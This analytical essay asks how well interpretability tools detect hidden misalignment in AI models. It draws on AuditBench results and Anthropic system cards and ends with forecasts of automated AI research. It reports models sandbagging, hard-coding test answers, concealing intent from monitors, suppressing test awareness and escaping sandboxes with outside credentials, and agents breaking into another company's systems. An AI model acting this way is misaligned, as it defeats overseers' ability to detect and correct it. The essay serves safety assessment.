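Each row covers 14 models, so across the whole benchmark the gains and losses from white-box tools almost cancel out. Much of the loss came from one tool, which pushed the model's internal activity in the direction of honesty. The model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The success rate with that tool was 22.3 per cent. The other four white-box tools raised the success rate by only roughly three points on average.

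The best black-box tools did far better. The strongest averaged 58.0 per cent across all the models, and two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. In the strongest, a helper model supplies many different openings, and the model being tested continues them as raw text, outside the usual conversation format. This works especially well on models that learned their behaviour from documents, presumably because they tend to reproduce something like those documents. The tool may not have this advantage with a real model that has a bad goal.

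White-box tools sometimes helped the investigator find behaviours that chat alone missed. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But with two of the black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 attempts. None of the white-box tools helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. The tool that worked had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

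Investigators sometimes had relevant evidence but still failed to identify the planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder turned up a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

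Newer tools have improved on these results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and they were among the best white-box tools on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report the behaviours they had learned. An investigator with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next-best method and 44 per cent for the best white-box one in the same comparison. The lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0 per cent for their best black-box tool.

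It's debatable whether this counts as interpretability. An auditor needs access to the model's weights to add the adapter, but the output is the model's own report, not an explanation of its mechanism. The adapter got 50 of the 56 models (89 per cent) to state their behaviour at least some of the time. An auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to pick out the true report, so 89 per cent isn't the rate at which audits would succeed.

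AuditBench's scoring is also generous. The investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so a success can include nine wrong guesses. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator wrongly flags a sound model. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of sound models, researchers would have to run it on 59 sound models without a false alarm.

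*Pando* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that white-box tools can get credit for finding a secret that a few plain questions would also have revealed. Its models make decisions by a rule that the researchers know exactly. Some have learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all, and the auditor can ask only a limited number of questions. A white-box method scores only if it predicts the model's behaviour better than black-box methods do. More benchmarks should work this way, since a release decision depends on what the internal evidence adds.

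### Planted flaws, natural flaws and bigger models

All these tests use artificial flaws, which may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model. A goal that emerged over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely. In one test of the *Activation Oracles*, the tool was given the difference between a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, and it identified that the model had been trained to give risky financial advice. An auditor can't make the same comparison if the flaw developed gradually and no clean earlier version exists.

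Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform without thinking about it, so their written reasoning didn't reveal it. A model that chose to sandbag might plan it in writing, where a monitor could read it. Or, as Taylor and colleagues point out, it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as unclear whether the gains that tools show on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. On balance, the planted flaws in AuditBench are probably easier to find than natural ones, given how much the results fell when the researchers changed only the training method.

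One rule of the sandbagging test favoured white-box methods. The team that prepared the models was not allowed to train them to defeat internal detectors, although earlier research had shown this to be possible.

The size of the tested models is another gap in the evidence. DeepMind's probes ran on a model with 9 billion weights, and AuditBench's main results come from one with 70 billion. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants came closest to the frontier, but it provides no evidence about white-box tools. Larger models may be harder to audit, but the AI agents that investigate them will improve too. AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable agent might well make better use of the same evidence. I expect this would help black-box tools as much as white-box ones.

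### How far this is from "most model problems"

If "most" means more than half, the best result on AuditBench, a success rate of 59 per cent, falls just short. It corresponds to about 33 of the 56 models, and 35 are needed to be confident that the true rate is above half. The best white-box tool in the same comparison, at 44 per cent, would find about 25, which is more relevant to Amodei's goal unless one counts the adapters.

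The tools are much further from finding problems "reliably". For the earlier assessor, who puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10 per cent, a test with a 59 per cent hit rate that finds nothing lowers the estimate to about 4.6 per cent, and one with a 44 per cent hit rate lowers it only to about 6.1 per cent. These figures assume a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but nobody has measured the actual rate for these tools. Either estimate would give little reassurance to someone deciding whether to release a model that could do serious damage. Results were also worse than the averages on the models that most closely resemble a capable deceiver, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate across tools on those models was 22.2 per cent.

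The measured results therefore suggest that interpretability tools can help find some problems but are far from reliable, even on flaws that researchers planted in models weaker than today's best. Encouragingly, progress can be measured. Unlike the coverage percentages, AuditBench results come from a fixed set of models with known answers, so a better tool next year should score higher, and the two scores would be comparable. A score of 90 per cent on the hardest models, with sound models included in the test and few false alarms, would be strong evidence that Anthropic's 2027 goal was within reach.

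## What interpretability contributed to assessments of released models

A tool that misses more than half of planted flaws can still be useful in an alignment assessment, because the developer also has evidence from test conversations, simulated tasks and training records. The tool's value depends on how much evidence from the model's internals adds to these other sources. Nearly all the public evidence on that question comes from Anthropic. Neither OpenAI's list of the approaches it invests in for measuring alignment nor Google DeepMind's framework calls for interpretability, though both companies may study their models' internals more than these documents require.

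### From an experiment to a routine check

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used interpretability to fix a behavioural test by removing the model's internal direction for "I am being tested". Without access to the model's internals, Anthropic would have needed scenarios so realistic that the model would not recognise them as tests, and these get harder to build as models improve. Anthropic still based its assessment of Sonnet 4.5 on the model's behaviour.

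Early in 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with interpretability methods". It listed activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, the kind of diagram used to explain the Dallas answer. Natural language autoencoders also revealed that the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Anthropic's Risk Report that February described this work in a section of less than a page, called "Exploratory interpretability investigations". By October, when Anthropic retired its Roadmap goal, it was calling interpretability an important part of its assessments.

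### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a small number of outside customers but not to the public. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier Claude models at software engineering and cybersecurity, and it sometimes broke rules to finish a difficult task.

Internal evidence helped to show that some of these actions, which might have looked like carelessness from the transcripts alone, were not honest mistakes. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment chapter, researchers regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation active while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The model also occasionally considered, without writing it down, how an automated grader would score its work.

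One method used an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had trained to describe samples of internal activity in words. It resembles the describing half of a natural language autoencoder, and it can make things up. The researchers therefore counted a concept as solid evidence when it appeared consistently across positions in the text, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card. This protects against one-off inventions but would not help if the verbaliser wrongly mentioned concealment whenever the model deleted a file, because the same mistake would appear at every position.

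Using another method, researchers found directions for emotions by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters who felt them. The model took more destructive actions when they pushed it towards positive emotions and fewer when they pushed it towards negative ones, perhaps because positive emotions make it less likely to stop and worry. This result is causal, so it is better evidence than a label on a feature, but it is hard to know how it should affect a release decision.

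Anthropic also estimated that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview considered whether it was in a test without saying so. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions testing can't produce such a figure. Yalvaçer suggests in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the card's combination of white-box analysis and measurement of test awareness may be its most innovative part.

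A representation of concealment doesn't prove an intention to conceal. A person who thinks "this would look like a cover-up" may be about to commit one or to avoid one. The evidence of intent is stronger here because the model was breaking a rule at the time. But the bad behaviour was already known, so the finding is little evidence of how often the methods would find a problem in a model whose transcripts all looked clean.

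Anthropic gave the interpretability evidence little formal weight. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk assessment published alongside the card, lists what informed the company's view of the model's alignment: an alignment audit, early use inside the company, checks on the training, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Interpretability is not on the list, although the audit could draw on it.

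Anthropic's argument from earlier models mentions interpretability by name. Anthropic reasons that those models could not reliably hide a bad goal across a huge volume of use, so if one of them had consistently pursued such a goal, somebody should have seen warning signs. Nobody did, so Anthropic concludes that its way of developing models probably doesn't tend to produce such goals.

Behavioural evidence could miss a model that decides it must not be caught and does nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that models up to Opus 4.6 could have kept this up without any lapses, and is "further reassured by the limited amount" of white-box work on recent models. This is a good use of internal evidence, because good behaviour doesn't show that such a model is safe. But Anthropic uses it only to support a claim about past models, and it gave the whole argument less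 weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than before. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### The unresolved result in Opus 4.7

Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Evaluation came up in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts from its standard behavioural audit. But allthings.how reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models.

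The natural explanation is that the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test, without saying so. But suppression might also have disturbed the model more generally, and a confused model may say false things. Researchers can separate these explanations by pushing the activity equally hard in unrelated directions chosen at random. Suppose the model deceives in 1 per cent of conversations normally, 6 per cent with test awareness suppressed and 2 per cent with a random push. Most of the rise would then be related to the model's beliefs about testing. If the random push also gave 6 per cent, the result would be almost no evidence about those beliefs.

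Anthropic acknowledged that the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it. It had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section, and the comments mentioned time pressure and open questions about test awareness.

The decision to release the model may have been reasonable, since deception could have risen from a very low base and Anthropic already had a more capable model in limited use. But a partial signal is most valuable when it gives a developer grounds to stop and investigate, and Anthropic released the model before it had finished investigating this one. If that became normal, good interpretability results would make developers more comfortable releasing a model, but bad results would not affect their decisions.

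### Would the August Risk Report stand without it?

Anthropic makes its case most fully in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The misalignment section concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic uses only internally and describes as somewhat more capable.

The report defines a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. According to the definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, this person might need "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Under this definition, a model that schemes in a single pass through its layers is misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. Only something like a near-complete account of the model's computations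 could directly establish whether it is misaligned, so Anthropic has to argue from much weaker evidence.

Claim 3 in the argument is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". *Severe* misalignment could contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists, such as tampering with safety research. *Pervasive* misalignment occurs over so wide a range of inputs that testers would expect to come across it. Anthropic supports the claim in four ways:

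- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed bad training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Interpretability contributes mainly through the alignment assessment, and perhaps through experience with earlier models, as it did in April. It also bears on Claim 1, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. These include reasoning without writing it down, keeping a secret out of written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave. Anthropic concludes from tests that models do these things badly, but a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and underperform. Mowshowitz raises this problem and says evidence from natural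 language autoencoders provides some reassurance.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it accepted that the new model's abilities weakened the support from the alignment assessment, and therefore weakened Claim 3. But it considered its conclusions "overdetermined", according to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, meaning that the remaining evidence was enough. By that reasoning, Claim 3 would presumably also hold without the white-box part of the assessment.

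That reasoning works only if the four kinds of support would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of severe misalignment is 10 per cent based on experience with earlier models. If the assessment leaves out interpretability and each of the other three kinds of evidence divides the odds by three, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent.

Now add a 5 per cent chance that the model can hide so well that none of those three would have revealed anything. The estimate more than doubles, to about 0.9 per cent, and well over half of what remains comes from the case where the model is hiding. (This is a little harsh on the evidence about training, since Anthropic inspects the training tasks as well as the model's behaviour.)

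The assessor then runs a white-box test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models, and the test finds nothing. The estimate falls from 0.9 per cent to about 0.7 per cent if the test catches 30 per cent of misaligned models, whether or not the misalignment is hidden, and to about 0.05 per cent if it catches 95 per cent.

On these assumptions, today's interpretability hardly affects the conclusion, which depends mostly on Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Reliable detection would change this, because the assessor would no longer have to assume the model is bad at hiding.

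Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 as Anthropic frames it, because he thinks people would probably notice truly pervasive misalignment even though "we're pretty blind". He is much less convinced that a model's awareness of testing only partly undermines the alignment assessment, and points out that it would undermine the assessment most if the model were dangerous.

Outsiders have had little chance to examine the internal evidence. In October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the report. They could therefore judge whether its argument held together, but couldn't repeat experiments on the models' internals. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages,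 but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

### Seven weeks at the front

Anthropic warned in its Roadmap that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. The pace of its releases shows how little time that can be. The company published system cards for Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June and September 2026, and announced Mythos 5.2 in November. (Each Mythos model in this list shares its weights with a Fable model, which has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone.)

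| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

The average gap is 31 days, and it would be shorter if the table included Claude Sonnet 5.5. Not every release takes the capability lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that, across all developers, the leading model stays ahead for a median of about seven weeks. So if researchers began a seven-week study of each leading model on the day it took the lead, about half the models would be overtaken before the study ended.

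Such a study would still be useful because people keep using a model after a better one appears, and its successors may share its flaws. But it would come too late to inform the decision to release that model, and assessors would need some reason to think the next model had similar internals before applying the results to it.

Anthropic already carries conclusions forward in this way. In the Opus 5.5 card, it says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low overall and refers the reader to the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz gives that report's coverage date as 15 July, ten weeks before Opus 5.5 came out and nearly seventeen before Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has said that all its recent system cards include some interpretability evidence, so it presumably did fresh work on Opus 5.5, but it had written the main argument for other models.

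For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed the August claims and recorded what had changed. Mowshowitz likes this format but worries that it will keep old arguments in use after they stop being credible, because each change from the original looks too small to matter. With a new model nearly every month, the changes accumulate quickly. Evidence from a model's internals transfers especially poorly, since researchers have to train a new sparse autoencoder or verbaliser for a model with different weights.

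The pace also affects which methods researchers use. They can quickly repeat the subtraction they used on Sonnet 4.5 with each new model, but circuit tracing takes far longer. Methods that fit into a release schedule tend to answer questions researchers already have, while slower ones are better suited to discovering something unexpected. A developer in a hurry will therefore tend to collect partial evidence about known concerns.

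The relevant deadline may be the start of internal use rather than release. Model 2 has no release date, and a model disposed to tamper with safety research could do so as soon as staff began using it. For this reason, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests for Mythos Preview before making it available in its internal agentic tools (*Section 4a*). If ten people traced circuits for the whole 24 hours, at three hours a prompt, they would get through 80 short prompts and gain a satisfying insight into about 20.

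### Models that are harder to read

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 broke out of a restricted environment less often than earlier versions. The company deliberately weakened the environment and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

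However, Mythos 5.2 and its Fable twin also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The low escape rate might reflect better training, or it might partly reflect this suspicion. Opus 5.5 escaped almost as rarely, in 3.3 per cent of tasks, while voicing suspicion less often, so suspicion is probably not the whole explanation. Running the same tasks again with the model's test awareness suppressed would check this directly.

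Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 draws on interpretability research, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Interpretability was less visible in April, when it was not on the list of evidence about Mythos Preview. Anthropic again judged the risk to be low.

A model's written suspicion that it is being tested weakens the test, but it doesn't reduce monitorability, which is how far people can read a model's intentions from its outputs and written reasoning. A model that writes "this is probably a test" is easier to monitor than one whose suspicion doesn't appear in its text.

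The evidence that monitorability is falling is that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 than in the models its August report covered, though Anthropic did not consider them strong enough to invalidate Claim 1. This fits Lindsey's observation that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. In Mythos Preview, written reasoning could already look innocent while internal activity pointed to concealment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have reason to worry about the trend, since DeepMind's example of an extra safeguard at its stealth level is monitoring written reasoning.

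As written reasoning becomes less informative, assessors need better internal evidence to keep the overall risk estimate the same. In the example above, suppose that the chance of a model hiding successfully rises from 5 to 20 per cent and nothing else changes. Without a white-box test, the estimated chance of severe misalignment rises from 0.9 to about 2.5 per cent. To bring it back to 0.9 per cent, the assessor would need a clean result from a test that catches about 65 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of sound ones. That detection rate is well above the 44 per cent that the best white-box tool in the *Introspection Adapters* comparison achieved on planted flaws in a weaker model.

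If a model were certain to evade every behavioural test, those tests would provide no evidence, and the assessor's estimate would return to 10 per cent. Only the white-box result could then lower it.

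## When the capability tiers arrive

Developers announce when their models reach a capability tier, so part of the timeline does not have to be forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI have made such announcements several times since May 2025, often before they had proof that the model could do what the tier describes.

### Tiers reached so far

| Date | Developer and tier | Ability | What the developer decided |
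|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 protections | Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, High (biology) | Helping novices create known biological threats | Applied to ChatGPT agent as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Applied to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution |
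| February 2026 | Anthropic, CB-1 | As for ASL-3 | Treated as reached by its strongest models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, CB-2 | Helping expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Not reached by Mythos 5 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, automated AI research | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Not reached by Mythos 5.2, but "uncertain" |
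| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, automated AI research | As above | Reached, judging by expected future models |

CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's names for its two chemical and biological categories. "As a precaution" means that the company applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule the ability out. Those dates may be earlier than when models acquired the abilities, but they are the right ones for this comparison because that is when the stricter safeguards took effect.

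OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber capability in about seven months. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold may also be close. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not meet the threshold. Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 between its February and August Risk Reports, so judgments made before and after the change may not be comparable.

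Models have already reached some biology and cyber tiers, and they did so while white-box interpretability methods could offer only a partial signal. This weakened the case for releasing them only to a limited extent, since developers can test safeguards against misuse by trying to break them. The Critical cyber tier is a partial exception, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may do so without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

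### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Understanding a model's aims matters most at the tier of automated AI research, because such a model would help build its successors. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold for this tier is fitting two years of progress into one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help.

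Anthropic had trouble showing whether it had crossed this threshold. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February case on automated research was not adequately supported. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording and said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

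In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, though it estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5.

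By then METR was partway through an examination of Anthropic's internal data, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and included interviews with about 15 employees. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, had improved on the index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

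The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR adds that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look high by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again just before the assessment ended. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

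Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is hard to reconcile with research only doubling in speed, unless they exaggerated or something else was holding the research back. For example, if staff work takes 55 per cent of a project's time and waiting for computers to run experiments takes the rest, making the staff 12 times faster would make the whole project only about twice as fast.

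METR's estimate is so close to the threshold that the wording matters. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra progress, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. No available method can reliably tell 1.8 from 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed it (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

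Anthropic appears to have accepted this a few days later. In an amendment to its share prospectus, filed on 10 November, the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The day before, it had said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both quotations come from Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with the help of a bot. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

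If the determination stands, dangerous capabilities arrived before reliable interpretability in this tier too. When Anthropic reached its own research threshold, its internal tests detected fewer than half of the flaws planted in models weaker than the ones now speeding up its research.

### What the agents still can't do alone

A company can double its pace while people still direct all the work, so the threshold is well short of full automation. In its Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. Its systems arguably already accelerate AI research at Anthropic dramatically, but they do not yet fully automate it.

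OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and has published the best available figures on how much its agents can do without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of 18 November, estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) but badly at writing code for the systems that serve finished models (25 per cent). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

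A research project is a long chain of such tasks. If a project needs five of them, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, and nobody steps in, the chance that all five succeed is about 2 per cent. The agents are already very useful because people do step in, so we can infer little from their usefulness about when they could work alone.

They also have to come up with ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers said people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described ideas that had emerged in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

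A test by Epoch AI suggests that this is still a weak spot. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. The test covers only one technique, but it is a fair test of the part of research that success rates on short tasks don't measure.

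METR came to a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

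### Time horizons that outgrew the test

Many forecasts of full automation start from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the stated rate.

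On this measure, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about four minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about twelve hours. At a success rate of 80 per cent, however, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 1 hour and 10 minutes.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Once a model solves nearly every task in the test, its success curve crosses 50 per cent beyond the longest tasks, and one or two lucky successes can move the estimate by many hours. A longer test is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each new task. According to the title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving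 rapidly* and are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasters can still extrapolate, and the choice of trend affects the result less than one might expect. From a starting point of 16 hours in March 2026, the time horizon would have to grow tenfold, or double about 3.3 times, before a model could complete half of all tasks that take a person a working month of 160 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for models since 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

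- With a doubling time of 89 days, models reach a working month around January 2027.
- With four months, they reach it in about April 2027.
- With 196 days, they reach it around the end of 2027.

The bigger uncertainty is how a one-month result on a benchmark would translate to real work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. Seven months earlier, a benchmark had put another company's model at 16 hours or more. The models and kinds of task differ, but real research seems to be several times harder for AI than the benchmark suggests. Its goals are vaguer, and a mistake may not show up for weeks.

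### Why the dates run from 2027 to 2050

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Status of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates top research teams | As soon as early 2027 | Plausible, with no probability given |
| AI Futures Project | AI takes over coding, then the rest of AI research | March 2027, then later that year | One scenario, published in April 2025 |
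| Benjamin Todd | Near full automation of research at Anthropic | End of 2027 | Extrapolation from Anthropic's figures |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Forecast by about 1,800 people |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Forecast by about 1,900 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, according to superforecasters | 2047 | Median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
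| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, according to experts | 2050 | Median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. The early dates are mostly for automating AI research, which involves a lot of code, gives quick feedback, and is what AI companies are trying hardest to automate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that automated AI research but did not meet this standard in law would not qualify.

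The institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 also assume that most of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate for this was an 80 per cent chance. If the condition is met, there is an even chance that AGI arrives by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 40 per cent. Without the assumption, the experts' date would therefore be later than 2050.

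Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosts two easier questions. The "weakly general" system must pass tests that include a written Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The "first general" system must also assemble a model car. Difficulty with robot hands could therefore delay the second system by years without slowing automated research.

The broader forecasts also predate the latest evidence. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, and the Metaculus dates are from July. Both came before OpenAI declared the Critical cyber tier and METR assessed Anthropic. Some forecasters have since moved their dates forward.

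People disagree about feedback as well as definitions and timing. If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up more. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that AI can speed up engineering quite a lot before it speeds up overall progress much, because the large gains come only at a higher level of ability. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, which favours the faster view. But its opinion on bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more detailed data, and it says it isn't confident in its current one.

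### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of models' test scores have mostly been too low. In late 2025, Greenblatt expected METR's trend to reach a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached at least that in March 2026, about nine months early. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and within weeks she thought the software engineering ones were "much too conservative", as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

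Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2. This miss is less certain than the others, since METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3.

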